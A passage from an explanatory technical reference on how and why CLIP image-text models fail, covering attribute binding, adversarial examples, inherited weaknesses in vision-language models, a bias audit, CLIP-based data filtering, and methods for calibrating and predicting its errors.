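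The image embeddings of OpenAI's CLIP retain some information about which colour belongs to which object. A simple classifier trained on them identified the objects in two-object scenes, including their colours, with 96% accuracy. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted one object's vector from a scene's embedding and added another's, the result usually matched the embedding of the edited scene. But CLIP seems to have no general rule for combining a colour with a shape. When they trained networks to predict its image embeddings from lists of colours and shapes, the predictions for unseen combinations gave the right object at most 20% of the time. If the image and text encoders each learn combinations case by case, there is little reason to expect their embeddings of a new combination to match.

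### What the loss pays for word order

Yuksekgonul and colleagues blamed the training task for CLIP's neglect of word order, and Lo calculates how little that task rewards correct pairing. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the wrong caption in a training comparison is the right one with its attributes swapped. (I include here wrong captions that contain the same words by accident.) A model that ignores pairing can tell almost all other wrong captions apart by their words. With swapped captions it has to guess, which costs at most $\log 2$, so correct pairing can improve the loss by no more than about

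$$\pi\log 2\approx0.69\,\pi$$

plus a term that is tiny if the other comparisons are easy. With one swap in a million comparisons, the possible improvement is less than a millionth. Lo's proof uses one wrong caption per comparison, whereas OpenAI used 32,767. At the same rate, an image would meet a swapped caption in about 3% of batches, so the reward would be larger, though still small.

A model that always gets the pairing backwards also incurs only a small penalty, which may explain why some models score below chance. On a test of attribute pairing where guessing would score 25%, Kang and colleagues report 22.2% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 20.2% for its ViT-B/16.

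Lo also tested whether CLIP fails because it has to give similar sentences similar embeddings. If a caption and its swapped version both have a cosine similarity of at least $1-\delta$ to a plain list of the same words, they can be at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$ apart. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the average distance was 0.24 and the limit was 0.94. Across all 18 text encoders in the study, the distance was between 25% and 35% of the limit. NegCLIP, whose training included swapped captions, had the highest percentage. The limit leaves plenty of room to distinguish swapped captions better, which supports the view that training is the main obstacle.

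The distances also predict which types of caption edit are hardest for models. Lo compared the distances with the accuracy of 14 models on SugarCrepe and found a correlation of 0.99 across edit types, with swaps the hardest. The comparison covers only five types, so the evidence is weaker than 0.99 suggests, but the prediction can be made without images. The distances do not predict a model's answer for a single picture.

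There may be a more lasting limit on nested descriptions. Lo considers encoders that represent each phrase by combining the vectors of its parts and scaling the result to length 1. If every phrase has two parts, each extra level of nesting halves the difference a swap makes. In simulations with 512 dimensions, swaps were reliably detectable only to a depth of two. The proof for a finite number of dimensions is still missing a step, and CLIP may not represent phrases this way.

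Kang and colleagues' remedy is to compare every word with every image patch, instead of comparing one vector for the whole text with one for the whole image. A small network then scores the resulting grid of similarities. Adding this method to CLIP's ViT-B/16 raised accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7% on a test of spatial relations, and from 41.5% to 48.6% on NegBench's COCO questions. The word and patch outputs evidently contain information that the usual score doesn't capture, but these gains don't prove that comparing single vectors could never work.

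### Why tiny changes to pixels have large effects

The arguments about the modality gap concern what happens after an embedding has moved, and do not explain why an invisible change to the pixels can move it so far. The gap may still make some attacks easier. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes artificial images that score highly with many unrelated texts at once. Real photographs have fairly low similarities to their own captions, which leaves room for an artificial image to score higher. Bringing the centres of the image and text embeddings together reduced the effect.

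Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a more general explanation. They consider the set of all images that CLIP matches closely to a given text and ask in how many directions this set extends. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the similarity reaches 0.6. For comparison, ordinary photographs reach about 0.3 with a simple description. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples in direction $j$, the effective number of dimensions is

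$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

A set that varies equally in ten directions and not at all in any other has an effective dimension of $d=10$. For CLIP's ViT-B/32, the sets had more than 135,000 effective dimensions out of 150,528 possible, while sets of real photographs had about 20. A meaningless string of letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

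A set that extends in almost every direction should pass close to almost every image. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise with a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. If the ellipsoid is large enough, its expected squared distance from a random image is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

so each missing dimension adds a sixth. For small pictures with 3,072 colour values, and an ellipsoid of realistic size, the squared distance falls from about 500 when $d$ is low to about 50 when the ellipsoid fills every dimension.

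Even the much smaller squared distance of 50 is too large to explain the attacks. Spread over 3,072 values, it means a typical change of 0.13 per value, or about 33 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, while real attacks succeed with two steps. The measured dimensions also partly reflect the method, because samples that start from different random noise already vary in every direction. If a small change is enough to reach the set from any starting point, the samples will still vary in every direction at the end. In that case, the result describes CLIP's vulnerability more than it explains it.

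The theory predicts that networks with lower-dimensional sets should be harder to attack. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks, although adversarial training could produce both properties without one causing the other. The theory also fits the finding that attackers could make LLaVA produce any of six chosen sentences. It implies that small harmful changes exist for almost every image, but an attacker still has to search for them, and the theory does not predict which of them will also fool a different model.

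## Failures in larger models and in practical use

Most people who use CLIP do so without knowing it, because it is usually part of a larger system. It may be the image encoder of a large vision-language model, or the tool that selected another model's training data. Some of its failures carry over to the larger system, but the rest of the system can make up for others.

### Pairs of images that CLIP can hardly tell apart

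A language model receives only the numbers that the image encoder produces, not the picture itself. If two different pictures give nearly the same numbers, the language model has little information to distinguish them. Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched ImageNet and a LAION collection for such pairs. They judged whether two images differed using DINOv2, the encoder trained on pictures without captions. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

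They then examined the pairs by eye and wrote 300 questions about the differences in 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25%. On this test, called MMVP, GPT-4V scored 38.7% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which means they got at least 91% of the pairs right.

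Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and wrote a version for CLIP models, with 15 image pairs per pattern. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 matched both images to their captions in 19.3% of the pairs. The best model, a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN data, scored 39.3%, and a model with five billion parameters scored 33.3%. Tong and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data help with only two of the nine patterns. The scores for single patterns are too noisy to support this, because, as *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out, one pair moves a pattern's score by 6.67 points. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 got eight of the 15 colour pairs right at its standard image size, but only three with larger images.

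The patterns that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard for the larger models. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use a CLIP encoder. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models inherit the encoder's weaknesses. But the correlation was similar for Google's Bard (0.79) and Gemini (0.72), which are not known to use OpenAI's CLIP, so some patterns may be hard for every model. With only nine patterns, a measured correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9.

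Changing the encoder is a better test. When Tong and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 DINOv2's outputs alongside CLIP's, its MMVP score rose from 24.7% to 31.3%. In the original LLaVA, a blend of 75% DINOv2 and 25% CLIP raised the score from 5.5% to 18.7% but made the model worse at following instructions. MMVP favours DINOv2 because DINOv2 separates its pairs well, but that advantage may not be large. *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared three encoders in the same set-up, and DINOv2 scored 26.7%, CLIP 26.0% and SigLIP 2 38.3%.

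Similar embeddings do not prove that a model is blind to the difference between two images. The search compared one embedding per image, whereas LLaVA receives the output for every patch, which may still differ between the two pictures. A high similarity can also be correct. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) notes that images with opposite labels may share most of their other content. For example, two photographs of the same breed of dog on the same lawn should have similar embeddings even if the dogs face different ways.

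### Newer models on the same test and its successors

MMVP scores have risen a great deal. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.0% for the unmodified Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, but does not specify whether this is the share of pairs or of single questions. If it is the share of questions, the model got 60 of the 300 wrong. Those errors would affect between 30 and 60 of the 150 pairs, giving a score by pairs of between 60% and 80%. Either way, the score is far above GPT-4V's in 2023 and well below the volunteers'.

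Qwen3-VL still uses a contrastively trained encoder. *Penguin-VL* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL's developers started from a SigLIP model and trained it further, and *AppCon-Bench* (2026) describes the encoder as based on SigLIP 2. A larger model can therefore do better than GPT-4V on this test with an encoder that began with contrastive training, although the further training may have added details that SigLIP lacked. Other developers have moved away from CLIP-style training. The Penguin-VL model, for example, has an image encoder initialized from a language model's weights. The companies behind the leading closed models generally don't disclose their encoders, so outsiders can't tell how many of those models' mistakes originate in the encoder.

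The strongest models still fail on some visual questions that people find easy. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. They gave eight models three attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. GPT-6 Astra did best with 65.6%, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5% of the counting questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10.7%.

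These figures exaggerate the gap between models and people, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably and kept only those that all three people answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra's error rate of three-quarters on the counting questions therefore overstates how often it miscounts in general. *AppCon-Bench* found that most of the larger models did as well as people or better at judging the appearance of materials without a reference picture. The exception was LLaVA-1.6, which has a CLIP-based encoder but also an older language model.

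### Whether the encoder is at fault

A model can answer wrongly even when its encoder has captured the necessary detail. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined six models, with CLIP, SigLIP and other encoders, on questions for which changing the image hardly affected the output. Simple classifiers trained on each model's encoder could usually tell the changed images from the originals, but the model's most likely answer token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. This is evidence against blaming the encoder alone, although detecting that an image has changed is easier than detecting the detail a question asks about.

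The language model can also compensate for weak output from the image encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) interfered with self-attention in three CLIP-based models. Self-attention lets parts of an image exchange information. When the encoder's output carried less of this shared information, the language model largely recovered the lost performance. But *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about the outlines of objects builds up through the first two-thirds of the language model, then drops steeply.

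*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports that a model combining an image encoder with a language model can fail to recognise a concept that both parts have learned, if the paired images and texts used to connect them did not include it. Predicting such failures would require knowing what is in all three training sets, because counting concepts in the encoder's data alone would not reveal them.

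Choosing the best encoder for a larger model is hard without building the model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* trained all 210 combinations of 70 encoders and three small language models, and averaged each combination's scores on 11 benchmarks. The accuracy of a linear classifier on the encoder alone had a rank correlation of only 0.48 to 0.59 with these averages.

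The researchers' own measure, RAVEL, reached 0.82 to 0.90 without training any of the combined models. It takes a set of captioned images and finds, for each image $i$, the $k$ most similar images according to the encoder, $V_i$. It then finds the $k$ items whose captions are most similar according to the language model, $T_i$, and measures how much the two lists overlap:

$$S=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}\left|V_i\cap T_i\right|$$

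Here $n$ is the number of images. The score is high if the encoder places a picture of a harbour near other pictures of harbours and the language model does the same with their captions. An earlier method used the same formula and did much worse. Most of the improvement came from rescaling the embeddings so that a few dominant directions no longer determined which items counted as similar. RAVEL predicts average scores, so two encoders that it rates equally could still fail on quite different inputs.

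### Classification with and without a language model

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compares CLIP-type encoders used alone with LLaVA models that use the same encoders. It tests them on ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials. Each picture comes with four labels, the right one and the three wrong ones that a separate "selection" model ranked highest. The table gives results for two selection models. The LLaVA models in the table use the language model Vicuna.

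| Wrong labels chosen by | Model | Background | Material | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| ResNet-50 | LLaVA with that encoder | 92% | 89% | 91% |
| ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 97% | 96% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | LLaVA with SigLIP | 92% | 90% | 94% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LLaVA with that encoder | 57% | 45% | 42% |
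| CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP | 69% | 67% | 65% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LLaVA with SigLIP | 59% | 52% | 44% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that a language model helps when the labels are hard for CLIP, but the rise from 14% to 57% comes mostly from how the test was built. When CLIP scores a wrong label highest for a picture, the short list includes that label, so CLIP gets the picture wrong however few options there are. LLaVA makes different mistakes, so a list of four does make the task easier for it. The short lists were not based on SigLIP's predictions, and adding a language model to SigLIP lowered accuracy in all three columns.

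The result still shows that CLIP's encoder passes on more information than CLIP's own classifications reveal, as the largest LLaVA's results did with handwritten notes. How much of this information the system uses depends on the language model, so a buyer cannot predict a product's accuracy from its encoder alone. With the same CLIP encoder and the labels CLIP had chosen, accuracy on unusual backgrounds was 37% with Mistral, 49% with Llama 2 and 57% with Vicuna.

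The same study tested 84 CLIP models on ImageNet photographs labelled for ten kinds of variation. Relative to their overall accuracy, CLIP models did better than other classifiers on six of these, including small objects and unusual colours, but worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects. The weakness on poses fits CLIP's trouble with orientation and viewpoint in MMVP, even though these photographs, unlike MMVP's, were not selected based on CLIP's errors.

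### Medical and satellite images

Specialised images are harder for a general CLIP model because it may have learned little about them. In the tests of adversarial defences, both undefended CLIP models were much less accurate on satellite images than they were on average.

Training on images from the field can help a great deal, as it did for MicroCLIP, but specialised models keep some of CLIP's general weaknesses. Written words misled the skin-lesion model, and BioMedCLIP handled negation poorly.

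A hospital would want to know whether a model trained on images from elsewhere works with its own scanners and patients, and a user of satellite images would want to know the same about a new region. None of those tests measures this, which would require test images from hospitals or regions left out of training. MicroCLIP did worse on new cell types, so a high score on familiar data may not carry over to new data.

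### Class names in OpenAI's 2021 audit

CLIP's users write their own categories, so some failures depend on choices that its developers never see. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (not the Agarwal and colleagues who built COVAR) examined this for OpenAI in *Evaluating CLIP* (2021). They gave the ViT-L/14 model 10,000 photographs of faces from the FairFace dataset. The labels were every combination of seven race categories and two genders, plus three crime-related terms, such as "thief", and four non-human terms, such as "animal". The table shows the share of photographs in each group that received one of the offensive labels.

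| Group in FairFace | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Across all groups, 4.9% of the photographs received a non-human label, but the rate for Black people was nearly twice that of the next group. The groups ranked quite differently for crime-related labels, so testing for only one kind of insult would have given a misleading picture of who was at risk. Men received crime-related labels more often than women (16.5% against 9.8%).

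OpenAI's announcement reported that adding the label "child" greatly reduced how often CLIP gave young people an offensive label. For people aged 10 to 19, the share fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, but for people in their thirties, fifties and sixties, it fell by less than a percentage point. Adding a label doesn't change a photograph's similarity to the existing labels, so it can only take photographs away from them. In the remaining 14.7%, an offensive label must still have scored higher than "child".

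The probability threshold for reporting a label also affects the results. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP 300 occupations to choose from for photographs of members of the US Congress. When they kept only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the top labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

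The audit could show that such errors exist, but OpenAI could not test every list of labels that users might write. A developer with a fixed list can at least test it on photographs of the people it will be used on. The auditors chose the offensive labels themselves, so the results describe errors in a laboratory test rather than in a product.

### CLIP as a filter for training data

CLIP also affects models that don't contain it, because developers often use it to filter training data collected from the web. They compute the CLIP similarity between each image and its text, and discard pairs that score below a threshold. LAION-400M used a threshold of 0.3, and DataComp kept the top 30% of its raw collection, CommonPool. OpenAI's documentation puts any deployed use of CLIP out of scope, but developers have used data filtered this way to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

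Filtering training data with CLIP is popular because it improves accuracy on standard tests. In Tu and colleagues' comparison, it raised a ViT-B/16's average accuracy on ImageNet and its shifted versions from 43% to 53%. For a ViT-L/14 trained on a larger pool, accuracy rose from 72% to 75%.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited which kinds of image-text pairs CLIP filtering discards, using OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool. English texts made up 35.5% of a sample and passed the filter 48% of the time. If 30% of the sample passed overall, only about 20% of the texts in other languages passed, and English texts made up 57% of the filtered set. This gap is unsurprising for a model trained on English captions, but developers have used the same method to build multilingual datasets.

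The filter also discarded texts with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" more often than texts with other identity terms, and image-text pairs from non-Western websites more often than pairs from Western ones. Among images with a single face, Amazon's face software classed 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next category of website.

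Hong and colleagues call the general pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups that were already scarce often lost the most. Their figures on race fit this less well, since White faces were the most common but passed the filter less often than Latino or Black faces. Asian faces passed least often. The race groupings came from CLIP's own embeddings, so they may not be a reliable way to check a CLIP filter.

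The audit does not prove that a person's identity caused the exclusion. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careless image descriptions, which a good filter should discard. The audit also did not include training models on the filtered data, so the filter's effect on their accuracy is unknown. The trend between concept frequency and accuracy suggests that a modest difference in pass rates would by itself lower accuracy only slightly. For the largest LAION model in the study of that trend, if the filter kept 20% of a concept's pairs instead of 30%, accuracy on that concept would fall by about one point. The loss could grow if developers used each new model to filter the data for the next.

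### Failures recorded in use

The clearest public incident involves the dataset LAION-5B, which was no longer available to the public in December 2023 after a researcher, Thiel, had identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. Hong and colleagues recount that some of these images had also escaped the separate classifier that LAION used to mark explicit content. The CLIP filter measures only whether a text fits its image, so an abusive image with an accurate description can pass. The failure came from the builders' reliance on filters that could not guarantee the removal of such material, rather than from CLIP misreading an unfamiliar picture.

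There seems to be no public record of comparable incidents for the other failures in this reference. The wrong answers about dogs' orientation, the offensive labels and the errors on medical images all come from experiments, and no well-documented accident, misdiagnosis or wrongful accusation appears to have been traced to a CLIP encoder that misread a novel image.

A lack of reported failures is weak evidence that such failures are rare in practice. A user who gets a wrong answer from a vision-language model usually can't tell whether the encoder or the language model caused it, and can't find out which encoder most closed products use. Companies seldom publish their error logs. When CLIP wrongly leaves an image out of search results or a training set, the error is even harder to notice because nobody sees the image.

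## Attempts to predict when CLIP will fail

Users seldom notice CLIP's errors. An automatic warning would let them check the answers that are likely to be wrong and accept the rest. CLIP already gives a probability with each answer, and the simplest warning is a low one. Researchers have also trained separate networks to spot errors, and have looked for types of failure before users run into them.

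### How to score a warning

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, use the standard measure of calibration, expected calibration error. To compute it, a researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

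Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. In one group of 600, its average confidence is 95% and 88% of the answers are right. In the other group of 400, its average confidence is 60% and 63% are right. Its calibration error is $0.6\times7+0.4\times3=5.4$ percentage points.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence does not help to find mistakes. If a model is right 70% of the time and gives every image 70% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. To find mistakes, wrong answers need higher risk scores than right ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect scores give 100%.

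The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is closer to what a user would experience. It is the share of correct answers rejected when the user sets the threshold to catch 95% of the errors. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%.

Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on 13 datasets, where its average accuracy was 62.7%. When they used one minus CLIP's top probability as the risk score, AUROC averaged 81.8% and FPR95 averaged 70.6%. Their own trained predictor, ViLU, lowered FPR95 to 29.9%. For 1,000 images, of which CLIP classifies 627 correctly and 373 wrongly, those averages mean:

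| Risk score | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers rejected | Right answers kept | Accuracy of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own confidence | 354 | 19 | 443 | 184 | 91% |
| ViLU | 354 | 19 | 187 | 440 | 96% |

In this example, a person using CLIP's own confidence to find its mistakes would have to check 797 of the 1,000 images to catch 354 errors, even though the AUROC is above 80%.

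### Calibration of CLIP models

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) compared 83 CLIP models, 32 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 127 ImageNet classifiers trained without captions. It found that the CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated. Earlier work had suggested that CLIP was unusually well calibrated, but that result was based mainly on models trained on OpenAI's data. CLIP models trained on an 80-million-image part of LAION were much worse calibrated than standard classifiers, and CLIP models with similar accuracy could differ considerably in calibration if they had trained on different amounts of LAION data.

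Temperature scaling is a simple correction that replaces CLIP's temperature with the value that makes confidence best match accuracy on a set of labelled images. In the earlier example of a dog, a wolf and a fox, doubling the temperature from 0.01 to 0.02 would lower the probability of "dog" from 95.0% to 78.6%, but "dog" would still rank first. Tu and colleagues chose each model's temperature using half of ImageNet's validation images. After this correction, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy. Their calibration also improved on shifted sets such as ImageNet-A, where the other models showed no clear improvement.

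Temperature scaling can give more accurate probabilities, but it hardly helps to find errors. In tests by Lafon and colleagues, it raised average AUROC from 81.8% to 82.0% and lowered FPR95 from 70.6% to 69.5%. It raises or lowers the confidence of nearly all answers together, so their ranking by confidence barely changes.

The wording of the labels also affects calibration, which is how closely CLIP's confidence matches its accuracy. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP was less accurate but better calibrated with a single prompt than with OpenAI's 80.

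On satellite images, CLIP's confidence can detect errors poorly even though its calibration error is moderate. Jiang and colleagues measured a calibration error of 7.2 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures of land use, compared with 2.0 points on ImageNet. When Lafon and colleagues used the ViT-B/32's confidence to detect errors on EuroSAT, AUROC was only 64.1% and FPR95 was 87.6%. The model classified 35.8% of the images correctly. At those rates, a user who wanted to catch 95% of the errors in 1,000 images would keep 76 answers, and only 44 of those would be right. Across the datasets, confidence detected errors worst where CLIP's accuracy was low, and a user without labelled images can't know where that is.

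### Methods that make CLIP overconfident

Some methods, called test-time adaptation, improve CLIP's accuracy by adjusting it to the unlabelled images it is used on. Jiang and colleagues tested five of them on four shifted versions of ImageNet. One, DPE, raised the ViT-B/16's average accuracy from 57.2% to 63.9%, but also raised its calibration error from 5.0 to 22.4 points.

Much of the extra confidence is in answers that DPE did not change, and so did not make more accurate. On ImageNet-A, DPE left CLIP's answer unchanged for 61% of the photographs, but CLIP's average confidence in those answers rose by 29 points.

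Jiang and colleagues correct this by comparing each adapted prediction with the original one. They use entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the labels:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

If adaptation has lowered the entropy, the method raises the temperature just enough to restore it. This doesn't change the ranking of the labels, so DPE keeps its accuracy gain while its calibration error falls to 6.7 points. The method depends on CLIP's original uncertainty being about right. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, that uncertainty was too high. DPE had reduced the calibration error from 5.1 to 1.7 points, but the correction raised it to 5.4.

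An attacker can cause a more dangerous kind of overconfidence. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026; not the Lu and colleagues who edited the writing in attacked images) perturbed images from 16 datasets by at most 1/255. Three standard attacks reduced the average accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 from 64% to about 4% or less. On most datasets, the entropy of its predictions also fell, which means CLIP became more certain as it made more errors. A user who checked only the low-confidence answers would miss many of these errors.

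This is probably because an attack can keep adjusting the perturbation after a wrong label has the highest score. Widening the gap between that score and the others raises the wrong label's probability.

CLIP's probabilities also ignore how well the image fits the labels overall. Lu and colleagues try to recover this information by giving each label an amount of evidence,

$$\alpha_k=\exp\left(\frac{s_k+1}{0.07}\right)$$

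where $s_k$ is the image's similarity to label $k$. If every similarity falls by 0.1, the probabilities stay the same, but the total evidence falls to about a quarter. Their defence trains the image encoder to keep the evidence for an attacked image close to that for the clean one, which preserves both the ranking of the labels and the total.

The defence raised average accuracy under the strongest attack from 0.5% to 30.6%, but lowered average accuracy on clean images by ten points. Lu and colleagues also report better calibration under attack than with earlier defences. On satellite images, accuracy under the strongest attack was only 2.3%, compared with 11.4% for the older TeCoA defence. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embeddings of such images have too little reliable structure to preserve.

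### ViLU, a network trained to spot errors

ViLU is a small network that estimates the probability that CLIP's answer is wrong. It needs only CLIP's embeddings, so a developer can add it to an already trained model. Its input combines the image's embedding, the embedding of CLIP's chosen label, and an average of all the label embeddings, with weights that depend on the image. If CLIP labels an American Eskimo dog a Siberian husky, for example, the average can indicate that the possible labels also included another white, thick-coated breed.

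Lafon and colleagues train the network on images for which they know whether CLIP was right. If the network estimates the risk of an error as $r$, the loss for that image is

$$\ell(r)=\begin{cases}-w\log r & \text{if CLIP was wrong}\\ -\log(1-r) & \text{if CLIP was right}\end{cases}$$

and training lowers the average over each batch of images. The weight $w$ gives errors more influence when they are rare. It is about 2.3 when CLIP gets 90% of the batch right.

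On ImageNet, ViLU raised AUROC from 80.8% to 89.5% and lowered FPR95 from 71.3% to 47.4%. Most of the gain came from giving ViLU the label CLIP had chosen. With the image embedding alone, AUROC was 78.7%, below that of CLIP's own confidence, and adding the chosen label raised it to 88.8%. This suggests ViLU mostly learns which labels CLIP confuses. For example, CLIP often labels container ships as ocean liners, so a network trained on such errors can assign lower confidence to the answer "ocean liner".

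This knowledge is useful only while the labels and images stay similar. The next table compares FPR95 for ViLU and for CLIP's own confidence as ViLU's training data becomes less like the test data.

| ViLU trained on | Tested on | CLIP's confidence | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images from each test's own dataset | 13 datasets | 70.6% | 29.9% |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 71.7% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 70.9% | 73.1% |
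| Captioned web images (CC12M) | 12 datasets | 70.5% | 68.6% |

On datasets that ViLU did not train on, it is hardly better than the confidence CLIP already outputs. Its advantage shrinks from about 41 points to 2, even though the version in the last three rows also received CLIP's confidence as an input. Lafon and colleagues write that ViLU beat CLIP's confidence on all 12 of these datasets, but their own figures show it did worse on four. On car models, for example, its FPR95 was 84.1%, compared with 73.4% for CLIP's confidence.

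Further training on some labelled examples of the new images recovers much of the lost performance. With five sketches per category, ViLU's FPR95 on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 73.1% to 54.4%. But ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000 categories, so this took 5,000 labelled sketches, and a user who had those could also measure CLIP's accuracy on sketches directly.

*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism. In the paper's example, ViLU works well on photographs of lynxes but gives cartoon lynxes a high risk score whether CLIP is right or wrong. The score rises because the style has changed, which does not always cause CLIP to make an error.

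Zhou and colleagues instead model CLIP's image embeddings as overlapping clusters, one for each category. For each image, their method calculates how unusual the embedding is relative to all the clusters and how evenly it falls between them. An image far from every cluster may be of an unfamiliar kind, while one between two clusters is ambiguous. The clusters move as new, unlabelled images arrive, so cartoons may stop looking unusual once enough of them have appeared. Zhou and colleagues report better results than ViLU's, but their method moves the clusters using its own predictions of each image's category. If CLIP consistently mistakes cartoon lynxes for cats, the "cat" cluster could move toward them, making those errors harder to detect.

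### FailSAE and the errors it trained on

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, predict errors from features inside CLIP's image encoder and also try to identify their cause. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding $z$ as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{SAE}}=\lVert \hat z-z\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

where $h$ lists how active each feature is and $\hat z$ is the embedding rebuilt from them. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero. In this case there are 49,152 features. The method averages their activity over the image, keeps the 300 most active and passes them to a small classifier, which chooses between four outcomes: a correct answer, an error on an ordinary image, an error caused by corruption and an error caused by an attack.

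Ma and colleagues collected errors of all three kinds from the training images of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They made the corrupted images with speckle noise, blur, spatter and colour saturation, and the attacked images with small perturbations and visible patches. SuperMentor, in the table, is the best of the earlier methods they compared. The figures are for a CLIP ViT-B/16 and concern only whether its answer was right.

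| Dataset | SuperMentor: AUROC | SuperMentor: FPR95 | FailSAE: AUROC | FailSAE: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 38.6% | 93.9% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 61.6% | 85.6% | 55.5% |
| ImageNet | 77.6% | 70.4% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

FailSAE did best throughout, but on ImageNet a user who wanted to catch 95% of the errors would still reject almost two-thirds of the right answers. It worked less well on a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, where its AUROC on ImageNet was 70.9%. FailSAE cannot be compared directly with ViLU, because ViLU's tests had no corrupted or attacked images.

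The test errors came from validation images, but Ma and colleagues produced them by a process similar to the one they used for the training errors, so the classifier had already been trained on the kinds of damage it had to recognise. A strong attack makes CLIP misclassify nearly every image, so recognising the marks of that attack is almost enough to predict an error. The classifier could therefore score well more by detecting speckle noise and patches than by detecting any general sign that CLIP is about to fail.

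The experiment does not show whether FailSAE would detect errors caused by a misleading sticker, an unusual background, a doodle or an attack that was not in its training data. Training FailSAE without one kind of corruption or attack, then testing it only on that kind, would partly answer this. An attacker who knew about FailSAE could also search for a perturbation that fools both CLIP and FailSAE.

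The features give some idea of what goes wrong. Of the 1,000 features most often active on correctly classified images, 703 were specific to particular categories. For misclassified ordinary images, only 586 were, and more of the features were shared by many categories. This difference may be a result of the images being hard to recognise rather than the cause of the errors.

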